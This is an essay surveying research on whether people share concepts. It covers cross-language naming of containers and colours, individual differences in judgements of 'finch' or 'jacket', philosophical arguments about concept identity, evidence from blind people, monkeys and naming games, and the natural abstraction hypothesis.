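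The most useful evidence would be the names that speakers of many languages give to the same objects. *Everybody Likes to Sleep* (Kučerová and List, 2025) combines 17 object-naming datasets, covering 30 languages from 10 families, and links their items to a common list of concepts because each team had organised its data differently. The list makes it easier to see which items recur. But linking two words to one concept assumes that the words match, so it can't replace showing speakers the same 60 containers. *Centroid analysis* (Petrenco and Günther, 2026) proposes estimating a concept from human responses by averaging the embeddings of the words people say it brings to mind. A group needs to give about 245 responses per concept for the best results, which is practical for comparing a few dozen concepts across cultures.

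### Names against similarities

One interpretation is that names are a poor guide to concepts, and that people across cultures have much more in common than their vocabularies suggest. The containers are the best evidence. If speakers' concepts simply followed their words, Chinese speakers should have seen the 40 containers called *píng* as one group, but they didn't. Boster's students also sorted birds sensibly without any names for them, and Americans who rarely use the word "oak" still reason as if oaks were a kind.

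The opposite reading is that names are the categories that matter, because people use them to ask for things, write laws and label photographs. Hampton argues that some concepts depend on the physical world, some on social convention and some on personal experience, and he places the meanings of most everyday words in the social group. Convention can suddenly change what a word covers, as when astronomers voted in 2006 to stop counting Pluto as a planet. If convention also determines what counts as a bottle, there is no deeper category of bottles that the English word could fail to match.

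The first reading is probably right about how people see objects, but it is a problem for anyone looking for shared categories. Malt's three groups shared a similarity structure. When names are ignored, agreement across cultures goes up, but the boundaries between categories disappear. For living things the two readings rarely conflict, because names at the level of oak and robin mostly follow gaps that people can see. For containers and colours they do conflict, and someone would have to specify which language a learner should follow.

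The table puts the domains in rough order, from most agreement to least. The studies used different measures, so the order is approximate.

| Domain | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of household containers | Correlation between groups' sortings, three languages | Around 0.9 |
| Local mammals | Correlation of each group's tree with the scientific one, two cultures | Close to 0.8 for both, but only an indirect comparison |
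| Best examples of colours | Position of speakers' choices on a colour chart, 110 languages | Clusters near six English colours |
| Words for numbers, times and close relatives | Alignment of word neighbours, 41 languages | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| Words for common natural things, such as "dog" and "water" | Same | 0.28 to 0.38 |
| Words such as "feather" and "branch" | Same | 0.12 |
| Boundaries of colours | Number of basic terms | From two in Dani to eleven in English |
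| Names of household containers | Number of 60 containers under the most common name | 19 in English, 28 in Spanish, 40 in Chinese |

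## How much people who share a language differ

English speakers differ from Russian speakers in what they call a cup, and they also differ from each other. In 1973 the linguist William Labov showed people drawings of vessels that varied in height and width, and asked them to name each one. People mostly agreed about the vessels with ordinary cup proportions. As the vessels got wider, more people said "bowl", but they didn't all switch at the same width. They were also more likely to call a vessel a bowl if they imagined mashed potato in it than if they imagined coffee.

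Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg found the same pattern in 1978 across many other categories. People agreed about typical members and disagreed about borderline ones. They split almost evenly, for example, over whether a stroke is a disease and whether a pumpkin is a fruit. When McCloskey and Glucksberg asked the same people again about a month later, many changed their answers.

These changes of mind suggest that some disagreement at category borders comes from shared uncertainty, where everyone finds an item like the pumpkin hard to classify and guesses. Disagreement would matter more for a shared target if people were confident in their answers.

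Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, in *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments* (2025), tried to separate these two kinds of disagreement using cartoon faces. They had 253 people adjust one feature of a face at a time, such as the mouth or the eyebrows, and pass the face on to the next person. Some chains of people tried to make the face as happy as possible, others as sad or as ambiguous as possible. Another 684 people then rated the resulting faces for happiness, sadness and four other emotions.

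People disagreed most about the ambiguous faces when Liu and colleagues scored only whether the emotion was positive or negative. The average distance between two people's ratings was 0.88 for ambiguous faces, compared with 0.72 for happy ones and 0.71 for sad ones. But ratings of how happy a face looked varied more for the happy faces than for the ambiguous ones. So people also disagree about clear members of a category, though this disagreement is about degree and would hardly affect a learner that only had to classify faces as happy or not. Each person also rated each face only once, so some of the variation could come from people being inconsistent in their own ratings.

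### Counting the versions of "finch"

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues tried to count how many different concepts people attach to the same common word. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States. Half judged animals (finch, robin, chicken, eagle, ostrich, penguin, salmon, seal, dolphin and whale) and the other half judged ten American politicians.

Each person got one target, such as "finch", and saw all 36 pairs of the other nine animals. For each pair, they chose the animal more similar to the target and guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. Every question came up twice, and people gave the same answer both times on 88% of them, so they weren't answering at random.

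About 90 people judged each word, and each person made 36 choices. Two people with the same view of finches should still differ on about four of them, because one person's answers vary that much when the questions are repeated. Marti and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to sort people into clusters with nearly the same answers, rather than counting every different set of answers as a different concept.

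The model is known as a Chinese restaurant process, after the image of customers choosing where to sit. Suppose 89 people are already seated at various tables and one more arrives. At first, the new person's chance of joining each table is proportional to the number of people at it, and their chance of starting a new one is 1 in 90. The model then adjusts these chances according to how well the person's answers match those at each table, so someone is unlikely to join a table of 40 people if they disagree with most of them on 15 questions. The program starts with everyone at one table and re-seats each person hundreds of times, until the arrangement settles.

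The model found between 5 and 13 clusters for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. The number of clusters can be misleading, since a word might have ten clusters with nearly everybody in the same one. Marti and colleagues also calculated the chance that two random people belong to the same cluster. If 90 people formed clusters of 45, 30 and 15, the chance would be 0.5² + 0.33² + 0.17², or about 39%. In the study, the chance ranged from 14% to 70% for the animals and from 13% to 33% for the politicians.

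A sample of 90 people will miss some rare concepts. To estimate how many, Marti and colleagues borrowed a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught. If many species turned up only once, there are probably many others that didn't turn up at all. In its basic form, the estimate is:

total = clusters found + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

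Here n is the number of people, f₁ is the number of clusters with one person, and f₂ is the number with two. Suppose 90 people form eight clusters, three of them with one person and one with two. The estimate is 8 + 0.99 × 9/2, or about 12 concepts. Marti and colleagues used a version with a further correction based on the clusters of three and four people, and estimated between 6 and 50 concepts per word.

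A second experiment checked the result by asking about features. Sixteen people listed adjectives for the animals or the politicians, and after some tidying up, 105 features remained for each group. Then 1,000 new people each answered yes-or-no questions, such as "Is a finch smart?", about two animals or two politicians. They again answered every question twice.

| | Experiment 1: similarity | Experiment 2: features |
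|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,799 | 1,000 |
| Self-consistency | 88% | 86% |
| Clusters per animal | 5 to 13 | 6 to 11 |
| Clusters per politician | 9 to 19 | 6 to 16 |
| Estimated concepts per word in the population | 6 to 50 | 6 to 66 |

The ranges of cluster counts are similar in the two experiments. Marti and colleagues also argue that the same words have the most clusters in both experiments, because the cosine similarity between the two lists of counts is 0.92. That figure is not evidence for their claim, because cosine similarity is high for almost any two lists of positive numbers that don't vary much. Two unrelated lists with these ranges would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.9.

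People also disagreed mostly about matters of opinion. Nearly everyone said seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided on whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues accept that this could be a disagreement about the word "graceful". Nobody in either experiment had to pick out a finch or a seal, so the results are about similarity and beliefs. Two people in different clusters could still apply the word "finch" to exactly the same animals.

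### The 50% figure

Marti and colleagues report that agreement between people averaged 50%, ranging from 33% for one word to 62% for another. They interpret this to mean that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree about a typical question. But their measure can't be the ordinary rate of agreement if each question has two possible answers.

If a proportion p of people choose the penguin over the whale, the chance that two random people make the same choice is p² + (1 − p)². That is 82% if 90% choose the penguin and 58% if 70% do. In a large group, the lowest possible value is about 50%, when people are evenly split. With 90 people the minimum is 49%, because nobody is paired with themselves, which is still far above 33%. An average of 50% would also require an even split on nearly every question, but Marti and colleagues report questions on which 80% to 100% of people gave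 the same answer.

The article's main text gives no formula for the figure. It may be a rate of agreement corrected for chance, like Cohen's kappa, or a correlation between two people's answers. If chance agreement is one half, a corrected figure of 50% corresponds to raw agreement of 75%, and the range from 33% to 62% corresponds to about 67% to 81%. This is only a guess, but it would fit the other results much better. Two people would then agree on about three questions in four, while each agrees with their own earlier answers on nearly nine in ten. People would still differ, but much less than "as likely to disagree as agree" suggests.

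### What the number of clusters depends on

Some of the 36 questions have very little to do with anyone's concept of the target. For "finch", 20 of the pairs contain a bird and a sea animal, and the choice is fairly easy. Another six contain two sea animals, so people have to decide, for example, whether a finch is more like a seal or a salmon. The problem is worse for "whale", because six of the other nine animals are birds, so in 15 of the 36 questions people have to choose which of two birds is more like a whale.

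A person can answer such questions consistently without having thought about them before. Someone might always choose the bigger bird and someone else the one that spends more time near water. Because each answers consistently, the model could put them in different clusters, even though they might share all their prior beliefs about whales. The answer to even a sensible question, such as whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale, depends on whether one is thinking about ancestry or swimming. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that similarity depends on which aspects of things people compare, and they recommend testing how much the results depend on the choice of items.

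The number of clusters found also depends on how many questions people are asked. A single yes-or-no question could separate people into at most two clusters, while thousands of questions would probably reveal enough small but reliable differences to put everyone in a cluster of their own. Marti and colleagues say that their count is an underestimate because their test was short. But if the count keeps rising as the test gets longer, there may be no true number of finch concepts.

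The model's starting assumptions also push the count up slightly. Each person has only a small chance of starting a new cluster, but those chances add up over 90 people. With no data, the model would sort them into about five clusters on average, which is already the lower end of the range for animals. Strong data can outweigh these assumptions, so they don't invalidate the result. Marti and colleagues got similar numbers when they treated every possible grouping of the people as equally likely. However, most of the ways to group 90 people involve more than 20 groups, so this alternative also favours more clusters and is a poor test of whether there might be fewer.

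The model also requires an assumption about how noisy people's answers are. Marti and colleagues chose a noise level at which two people in the same cluster agree 88% of the time, to match how often each person gave the same answer when asked twice. They examine the effect of this choice in a supplement. People gave both answers in the same session, so they may have remembered the first one. McCloskey and Glucksberg's participants changed their minds over a month, and if people's judgments about finches change in the same way, some of the clusters reflect temporary opinions rather than different concepts. The model also uses the same noise level for every question, although people probably waver far more over the seal and the salmon than over the robin and the whale.

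Finally, the population estimates depend heavily on one-person clusters, and a careless participant can easily end up in one. In the example above, removing two of the three one-person clusters reduces the estimate from 12 concepts to between six and seven.

It is still implausible that everyone has the same view of finches. The gap between people's self-consistency and their agreement with others is too large, and the feature experiment also suggests that their views differ. But the evidence that some stable differences exist is much better than the evidence for any particular number of concepts.

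Participants thought that about two thirds of people would agree with them, almost regardless of how many actually did, and this may be the most robust result. Their guesses rose reliably only on questions where more than about 80% agreed. Even when hardly anyone shared their answer, most participants believed they were in the majority. This weakens any argument that people must share their categories because they rarely notice a difference.

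### Concrete and abstract words

People who share a language may agree more about dogs and cups than about abstractions. Wang and Bi (2021), in *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel*, compared 20 adults on 90 Chinese nouns, using ratings of how the words' meanings are related and the brain activity that each word produced. The nouns ranged from physical objects to abstractions such as "relationship" and "effect", according to Concepticon's *Concept list Wang 2021 90*. On both measures, participants differed more on the more abstract words. Wang and Bi could predict how much participants disagreed about a word from how much people experience it through the senses and how much through language.

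The review *Brain Signatures of Embodied Semantics and Language* notes that people agree more when they list properties of "dog" and "pizza" than of "intelligence" and "justice". This may be because experience with the same kinds of objects keeps people's concepts similar. Two people who have both handled cups have had much the same experience, while two people who learned the word "justice" from different conversations may not have. The review suggests another explanation, that abstract words tend to have more senses. If two people give different answers about "justice", one might be thinking of courts and the other of fairness, though each might have both concepts.

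Durstewitz (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, tested whether people's associations are more similar for concrete words, using 7,619 English words and controlling for the number of senses each word has. People saw a word and wrote down the first three words that came to mind. Concrete words produced more similar associations, but the correlation was only 0.166, so concreteness accounted for less than 3% of the variation in how similar the associations were.

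That may be partly because three associations are not much evidence about one person. Petrenco and Günther recommend at least eight responses per word to estimate an individual's concept. The distinction between concrete and abstract concepts is also not clear-cut. Banks, Borghi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus Paper*, agree that abstract concepts vary more from person to person, but argue that concepts differ along many dimensions at once. Blind people, for instance, can learn about colours only by talking to others, yet many know that red is closer to orange than to green.

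Durstewitz also looked for reasons why people's associations differ. The more two people differed in their distance from the equator, the more their associations with "insect", "agriculture" and "hail" tended to differ. The same was true of age for "ethnicity", "education" and "society". But the correlations were at most about 0.20, and he found no reliable effect for most of the words he tried.

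### Brains that respond differently to the same story

People who give the same answers might still represent things differently. Visconti di Oleggio Castello and colleagues used fMRI to record the brain activity of 24 people while they listened to stories (*Individual differences shape conceptual representation in the brain*, 2025). The stories lasted about two hours in total, according to a signed review on the page *Open reviews* (2025).

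The researchers used encoding models, which predict the activity in each small part of a person's brain from the meanings of the words in a story the person is hearing. If one spot becomes more active whenever the story mentions food, the model gives food-related words a large weight there. The weights form a map of how that person's brain responds to hundreds of concepts, and the researchers can subtract the responses everyone shares to see how each person differs.

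The main result, as summarised in *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (Durstewitz and Buehler, 2026), is that the person-specific part of the map explained over 30% of the variation in that person's brain responses, but less than 2% in other people's. Social concepts accounted for a disproportionately large share of the differences. In a short statement, *Individual differences shape conceptual representation in the brain* (2025), the Gallant Lab, which did the work, attributes the differences to cognitive traits unique to each person.

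The figures are good evidence that the differences are stable, because noise in one person's recordings wouldn't predict anything. It is less clear that they are differences in concepts, since two people's brains could encode the same concept in different places. *Shared visual categories, individual neural representations*, a conference abstract, describes programs trained to work out from brain activity which category a person was looking at. A program trained on the person's own earlier session was right 65.5% of the time, compared with 42.2% for one trained on matching brain locations in other people. Everyone in such an experiment may still recognise the categories perfectly well. Because brains may differ in this way, representational similarity analysis compares relations between items instead of the activity itself.

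The brain studies also don't fully support the idea that people share concrete concepts and differ over abstract ones. In *Neural Representations of Concreteness and Concrete Concepts Are Specific to the Individual*, Botch and Finn (2024) had people listen to four stories in a scanner. Each person's brain represented concreteness in a way that was consistent across stories but relatively unique to that person, whereas responses to abstract words varied.

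### What people write when they define a jacket

Durstewitz and Buehler asked 125 people to define nine everyday words in their own words, in 100 to 150 characters each. A language model converted each definition into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The "sharedness" of a word is the average similarity between pairs of people's definitions, on a scale where identical definitions score 1.

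| Kind of concept | Broad | Middle | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | plant 0.787 | flower 0.814 | rose 0.846 |
| Made by people | clothing 0.809 | jacket 0.847 | blazer 0.833 |
| Social | game 0.789 | board game 0.815 | chess 0.822 |

"Jacket" and "rose" were the most shared, with no meaningful difference between them, and "plant" was the least. Broad words were the least shared in all three rows. That fits Rosch's idea that the members of very broad categories have little in common, but the basic level was the most shared only for clothing. Natural concepts had no general advantage over the others, although one might expect nature to keep people's ideas of plants and flowers similar. Each cell has only one word, so the table can't establish much about whole types of concept.

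The scores all look high, but so do the scores for definitions of unrelated words. One person's definition of "rose" and another's definition of "jacket" would score about 0.67, so the useful part of the scale starts well above zero. One person's "rose" and another's "flower" would score about 0.80, slightly more than two people's definitions of "plant".

Some of the variation surely reflects what people happened to write rather than what they know. The model measures the similarity of their texts, and one person may mention that plants need sunlight while another, who knows this equally well, mentions that they are green. Four fifths of the participants were also not native English speakers, although all had to have advanced English, so this is only loosely a study of people who share a language.

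Durstewitz and Buehler also calculated that between 65% and 73% of the variation in similarity comes from some people's definitions being consistently far from everyone else's. They take this as support for the view that people have stable personal versions of concepts. But each person defined each word only once, so someone who gave an unusual definition of "jacket" would be far from everyone else even if they would have defined it differently a week later.

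The researchers tested whether people's definitions are related to how they use the concepts. Each person saw 18 pairs of descriptions and chose the one in each pair that better matched their understanding of a word. For "plant", one pair was a tall oak in a wild forest and a small orchid in a pot. The researchers predicted that people would choose the description closer to their own definition. This prediction was correct 63.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The practical ceiling was 89.3%, because people repeated their own choice that often when they saw the same pair again.

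Predictions of a person's choices can beat chance without using any information about that person. When the researchers used another participant's definition instead of the person's own, their predictions were still right 60.6% of the time, so the personal part of the definition added only 2.4 percentage points. Based on the published counts, ignoring the definitions and always predicting the more popular description would have been right about 72% of the time. What people have in common predicts these choices much better than what is distinctive about their definitions.

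Marti and colleagues' article doesn't report how often two participants agree, but the same counts can be used to calculate it. Averaging p² + (1 − p)² over the 18 pairs shows that two random participants agree 64% of the time, well below the 89% agreement of people with themselves. Agreement ranges from 50% for one pair of jackets to 98% for one pair of descriptions of clothing.

### Whether different beliefs mean different concepts

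All of these studies find that people differ in what they believe about things and in how similar they judge those things to be. Whether people who differ in these ways share a concept is a philosophical question, and one argument implies that hardly any two people have ever shared one.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore examined the following argument in their 1992 book *Holism*. Suppose that what you mean by "dog" depends on everything you believe about dogs. Those beliefs are connected to your beliefs about animals, pets and teeth, and so on, so the meaning of "dog" depends on everything you believe. Since no two people have exactly the same beliefs, they would never have the same concept of a dog.

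If the meaning of a word depends on all of a person's beliefs, then Carol, who thinks that dogs dream, and Dan, who doesn't, mean different things by "dog" and can't be disagreeing about dogs. Nor could anyone learn something new about dogs without replacing the concept they had before. Fodor and Lepore thought these consequences were absurd and took them as a reason to doubt this view of meaning.

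One response is that only some beliefs determine whether two people share a concept. Carol and Dan might share the concept of a dog, for example, as long as both think that dogs are animals. But this requires a principled distinction between the beliefs that make up the concept and other beliefs about dogs, and Quine had argued decades earlier that nobody could draw one.

Another response is to separate the concept from the person's understanding of it, a distinction Durstewitz and Buehler borrow from the philosopher Tyler Burge. In Burge's best-known example, a man believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis only affects joints, and he accepts the correction. His original belief was a false one about arthritis, rather than a true one about some private condition of his own. On this view, what people mean depends partly on the community whose usage they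 defer to, so two people could share the concept of a finch however differently they answered Marti's questions. But sharing a concept in this sense wouldn't make their inner states any more alike, so an engineer couldn't use it to decide what a model's internal representation should look like.

A third reply is that people need only similar concepts, not identical ones. Fodor and Lepore objected that this is circular. On this view, Carol's and Dan's concepts of a dog are similar because they share most of their beliefs about dogs. But to share the belief that dogs have teeth, they must have the same concept of teeth, so the explanation of similarity still depends on identical concepts.

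The philosopher Paul Churchland tried to define similarity without counting shared beliefs. He proposed that a brain represents something as a pattern of activity across many neurons. Each neuron's activity is one coordinate, so the pattern is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Similar things are close together in this space. Fodor and Lepore replied that points in two people's spaces can only be compared if the dimensions are the same, and two brains don't have matching neurons. Churchland's definition therefore still required people to have something identical, dimensions instead of beliefs.

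Churchland answered in 1998 that one can ignore the dimensions and compare the distances between points. Carol's and Dan's concepts of a dog would be similar if Carol's is roughly as far from her concepts of wolves, cats and chairs as Dan's is from his. Representational similarity analysis is based on the same idea.

In a 2000 article, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell compared how small artificial networks represent colours. They trained the networks to sort colours into categories, but encoded the colours differently for different networks. The networks also had different numbers of hidden units, the units between input and output, so their units couldn't be matched one by one. Laakso and Cottrell instead measured the distance between every pair of colours inside each network, then correlated those distances across networks. They found that the networks had arranged the colours in similar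 ways despite their different codes and sizes.

This answers the objection that similarity between different systems makes no sense without shared dimensions. It is weaker evidence that people's concepts actually are similar, because the networks were all learning the same categories, while Carol and Dan have lived different lives. Matching distances also can't guarantee that two points stand for the same thing, as with the mirrored colour experiences.

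If Churchland is right, it is more useful to ask how far apart two people's versions of "finch" are, compared with the distance from "finch" to "robin", than to ask how many clusters there are. Marti and colleagues treat any reliable difference in people's answers as a different concept, which is close to the assumption that Fodor and Lepore thought led to absurdity.

In *Computational reconstruction of mental representations using human behavior*, researchers reconstructed the visual concepts of eight observers from each person's responses to 750 trials over several days. When they placed all the reconstructions on one plane, different people's versions of the same concept clustered together. The versions of some concepts were more scattered. The paper's examples are water, field and sky, none of which is a separate object with clear edges.

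## Why people's categories agree

A machine is likely to learn people's categories unaided only if whatever makes people agree also affects the machine. If people group dogs together only because adults taught them the word "dog", there is no reason to expect a machine trained without the word to do the same.

There are three main candidates for the cause, and each predicts something different about who else should share human categories:

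- Structure in the world: some properties tend to occur together, and grouping things by them helps a learner to predict. Any good predictor should find the same categories.
- Shared bodies, senses and needs: people sort things by what they can see, hold, eat or fear. Only similar creatures should share the categories.
- Shared language and culture: people learn from each other where the boundaries are. Anyone who learns from human talk should share the categories, and groups that never talk to each other may not.

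Many categories probably have more than one cause. People build chairs to fit their bodies, so the chairs share properties that any observer could notice, and parents teach children the word. To separate the causes, researchers need cases where one of them is missing. People born blind hear the same language as sighted people. Monkeys have eyes and hands much like ours but no language. And when strangers name meaningless shapes that blend into one another, they have no natural gaps to follow.

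### What people born blind know about animals

John Locke thought that a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might suppose yellow was a texture. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) tested what blind people know about how animals look. Animals such as elephants are a good test because few people, blind or sighted, have felt their shape.

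The participants were 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people of similar age and education. They sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or in print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers then correlated how often the blind and the sighted participants had put each pair of animals in the same pile.

| Sorted by | Blind group with sighted group | One sighted person with sighted group | One blind person with sighted group | Ease of description |
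|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

The first column of figures compares group averages, in which individual quirks largely cancel out. The next two columns show how well one person's piles matched the sighted average. For shape, the gap between 0.60 and 0.46 could be due to chance, but a study with 20 people per group could easily miss a real difference of that size.

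The last column scores the labels that sighted people gave their piles. The score is higher when people use few words and agree on them, as they did for colours such as "white" or "black and white". Their labels for shapes were long and varied. If blind people learned what animals look like by remembering descriptions, they should have agreed with sighted people most about colour, but they agreed least about it.

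Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe differs most in shape from the others, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, presumably because the other two have long necks and legs. But 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Blind participants were also more likely than sighted ones to say correctly that sharks have scales (55% against 20%). Shark scales are very fine and hard to see.

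This kind of inference doesn't work for colour. Polar bears, swans and sheep are all white, and sighted people's colour piles barely correlated with how closely the animals are related (0.03, compared with 0.45 for shape).

Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, raised a problem with the argument from colour. People can easily say that a flamingo is pink when asked, but if they rarely mention it in conversation, blind people won't have heard such descriptions. Low agreement about colour would then be compatible with learning from descriptions. The answers about giraffes and hippos are still hard to explain without inference.

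Blind participants depended on language, since somebody had to tell them that an ostrich is a bird. But this helped them only because birds share feathers, wings and two legs. If the properties of animals were randomly mixed, nobody could infer what an ostrich looks like from knowing that it is a bird. So the results suggest that the broad kinds are useful because of structure in the world, and that these participants learned about them through language. The results can't establish whether someone with neither sight nor language would find the same kinds.

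Sight mattered more for finer distinctions. Blind participants tended to put all land mammals in one pile by shape, while sighted participants separated gorillas, bears and sloths from four-legged animals such as deer. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports something similar for judgements of meaning, where blind and sighted people agreed less about the similarity of birds than about the similarity of places such as swamps and bays.

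People seem to agree more about things they can hold. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, a preregistered study, participants used silent gestures to convey words. Blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too big to handle, but not for objects they could handle. Cups can be handled, so results about flamingos probably underestimate how much blind and sighted people agree about cups.

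Touch can also reveal some of the same structure as sight. *Sensitivity to Geometric Shape Regularity Emerges Independently of Vision* compared the mistakes blind adults made by touch with those sighted people made by eye when finding the odd one out among geometric shapes. Across 11 shapes, blind adults' error rates correlated at about 0.73 with those of sighted adults. Their correlation with sighted preschoolers' error rates was about 0.84, so years of geometry lessons are unlikely to explain the match.

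### Knowing about colour without seeing it

Blind people know more about colour than their sorting of animals into piles suggests. The National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) describes a later study from the same university, in which people born blind understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. But blind people may not use this knowledge when they judge how similar objects are. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which blind and sighted people's similarity judgements for common objects correlated at more than 0.88, but blind people gave colour less weight, even those who could say that bananas are yellow.

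People can also hold the same knowledge in different parts of the brain. Wang, Men and colleagues (2020), in *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain*, found that some regions support knowledge of objects' colours only in sighted people, while a region in the left anterior temporal lobe supports it in both sighted and blind people. Sighted people therefore seem to store colour knowledge in two forms, one derived from seeing and one from language and reasoning. The colour knowledge of a machine that learned only from text could at best resemble the second form, even if the machine answered every question about objects' colours correctly.

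### Monkeys and people looking at the same photographs

The inferotemporal cortex is the last stage of the brain pathway that primates use to recognise objects by sight. *Object Recognition in Inferotemporal Cortex* (Tanaka, 2017) describes recordings from 674 inferotemporal cells in two monkeys that were shown 1,084 images of objects. Single cells responded to moderately complex features, not to whole categories, but two objects of the same category tended to produce similar patterns of activity across all the cells.

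Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013), in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, compared monkeys with people using three tables of dissimilarities between 96 of these photographs. One table came from the inferotemporal cortex of two monkeys, another from fMRI scans of the same region in four people, and the third from 16 people who dragged the photographs around a screen to put similar things close together.

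The tables for human judgements, the human brain region and the monkey brain region all separated animate from inanimate things, and faces from bodies. The judgements more strongly separated humans from other animals, and natural from man-made things. Overall, the human brain table was more similar to the monkey brain table than to the table of human judgements.

Language can't be the cause of divisions that monkeys also have. The other two causes are harder to separate, because monkeys live in the same world as people and have similar bodies and needs. Mur and colleagues suggest that primates evolved to detect animals, faces and bodies because these matter for survival and reproduction. If that is right, a machine whose survival doesn't depend on animals might not treat them as a major category, however well it predicts.

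The comparison is also little help with cups. The split between natural and man-made things was one of the human additions. The human brain data correlated with the human judgements at only 0.19 for pairs of inanimate objects, against 0.34 for pairs of animate ones. Even if two mugs produced similar activity in a monkey's brain, that wouldn't show that the monkey treats mugs as a kind of thing.

More distant species have some of the same building blocks. According to an overview by Jan Kirchner, quoted by Erik and colleagues, fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have cells that respond to edges at particular angles, though these cells form a pinwheel pattern in only some species. Edges are useful to almost anything that sees, so this is good evidence for structure in the world, but an edge is much simpler than a category such as "dog".

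People may rely on language to learn things that monkeys can learn without it. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain*, report that macaques' brains represent the typical colours of objects although macaques have no developed language system. Another team reached a different conclusion about people, stated in the title of its paper, *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex requires a connection with the language system*. According to Neuroscience News' *Color Knowledge Tied to Language-Visual Brain Circuitry*, that team studied 33 stroke patients and 35 matched controls. Stronger links between the language and visual regions went with clearer colour representations and better performance on questions about objects' colours.

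### Strangers naming meaningless shapes

Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021) studied how communication affects people's categories when there are no natural gaps between them. For *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, they created a series of 1,500 shapes, each slightly different from the last. They randomly assigned 1,480 native English speakers in the United States to 80 pairs or to larger groups, 15 each of 6, 8, 24 and 50 people.

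In each round, two members of a group saw the same three shapes. One of them, the speaker, also saw which shape was the target and typed a label of up to six characters. Both earned 10 cents if the other member picked the target and lost 1 cent otherwise. In the larger groups, people changed partners every round. Everyone played at least 100 rounds, and together they came up with nearly 5,000 labels.

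The researchers then compared the vocabularies of groups that had never been in contact. They divided the number of labels two groups shared by the number of different labels that either group used. This overlap averaged 6% for two-person groups and 50% for groups of 50. If two vocabularies are the same size, a 50% overlap means that two thirds of each group's labels also appear in the other's. The two-person groups also divided the series in different places. The researchers found no reliable difference in how the groups of 50 divided it, which is weaker evidence of similarity than a direct measure would be.

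This happens, even though a larger group introduces more labels it could settle on, because a few labels, such as "crab" and "bunny", occurred to many people independently, while most occurred to hardly anyone. Suppose that 40% of people would call a certain shape a crab, and everyone else would think of a different word each. In 36% of pairs, neither person would think of "crab", and any word one of them suggested would start with the support of half the group. In a group of 50, about 20 people would think of "crab", and every other word would start with one supporter. Guilbeault and colleagues counted a label as having reached critical mass if at least a quarter of the group introduced it independently. In this example, "crab" would reach critical mass in about 99% of groups of 50.

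"Crab" probably didn't win simply because it was the best description. Pairs often tried it and then dropped it, and more rounds only made them more attached to their own labels. The researchers also ran six further groups of 24 in which 37% of the members were confederates trained to use rare labels. The confederates said "sumo" for the shapes that others tended to call crabs, and "sumo" beat "crab" in all six groups. The vocabularies of these groups overlapped by 58%, compared with 35% for ordinary groups of 24.

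The experiment shows that people can agree on categories that have no natural boundaries, and that a committed minority can change which categories they agree on. It doesn't show that communication alone would make separate societies agree. The groups never talked to each other, but their members all came from one country and spoke one language, so they started with the same favourite words. Two large groups that started with different favourites should settle on different vocabularies. That may be why languages with millions of speakers still have different categories for household containers.

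A machine trained on these players' conversations would learn to say "crab", or "sumo" if it were trained on the other groups' conversations. Training it on the shapes alone would give it no basis for drawing a boundary anywhere.

### Whether very different learners would agree

The natural abstraction hypothesis covers a much wider range of learners than people and monkeys. Erik and colleagues divide it into finer claims than Wentworth did. One is that most learners use parts of the same small stock of abstractions. Another is that a general-purpose learner can learn the rest when it needs them, as someone who has never seen snow forms the concept soon after seeing some. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if two learners have different categories today. Agreement among humans is weak evidence for claims about all minds, as Erik and colleagues say, because humans share all three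 causes of agreement.

An essay from May 2026, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, defends the more modest view that learners form similar categories when they face similar pressures in similar surroundings, and that agreement may break down when either changes. In the same way, sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies separately because both needed to swim fast through water. Squid also hunt in the sea but look very different from sharks, partly because they have no backbone.

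According to the essay, the most general thing that learners can share is physics, followed by scale (people mostly deal with things of around a metre, a second and a kilogram), the senses and, for some learners, human language. Aliens who lived at our scale would probably have categories like solid objects, liquids and containers. They would be more likely to have categories for apples and chairs if they had studied Earth or learned from human data.

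Both views can explain why similar learners agree, but they lead to different expectations when conditions change. The essay's example is image classifiers that label ordinary photographs as people do but can label an apple as a toaster after someone adds barely visible noise.

One reply in the comments on the essay is that nearly every learner faces the pressures that matter, because all learners need to predict accurately and save time and memory. A defender of natural abstractions argues this in more detail in the comments on an earlier critique, *Abstractions are not Natural*. A learner could predict what will happen to a mug by simulating every particle in it, but this would take an enormous amount of computation. If it used badly chosen categories instead, its predictions would be wrong. On this account, a learner has to use the natural abstractions to reason correctly with little computation.

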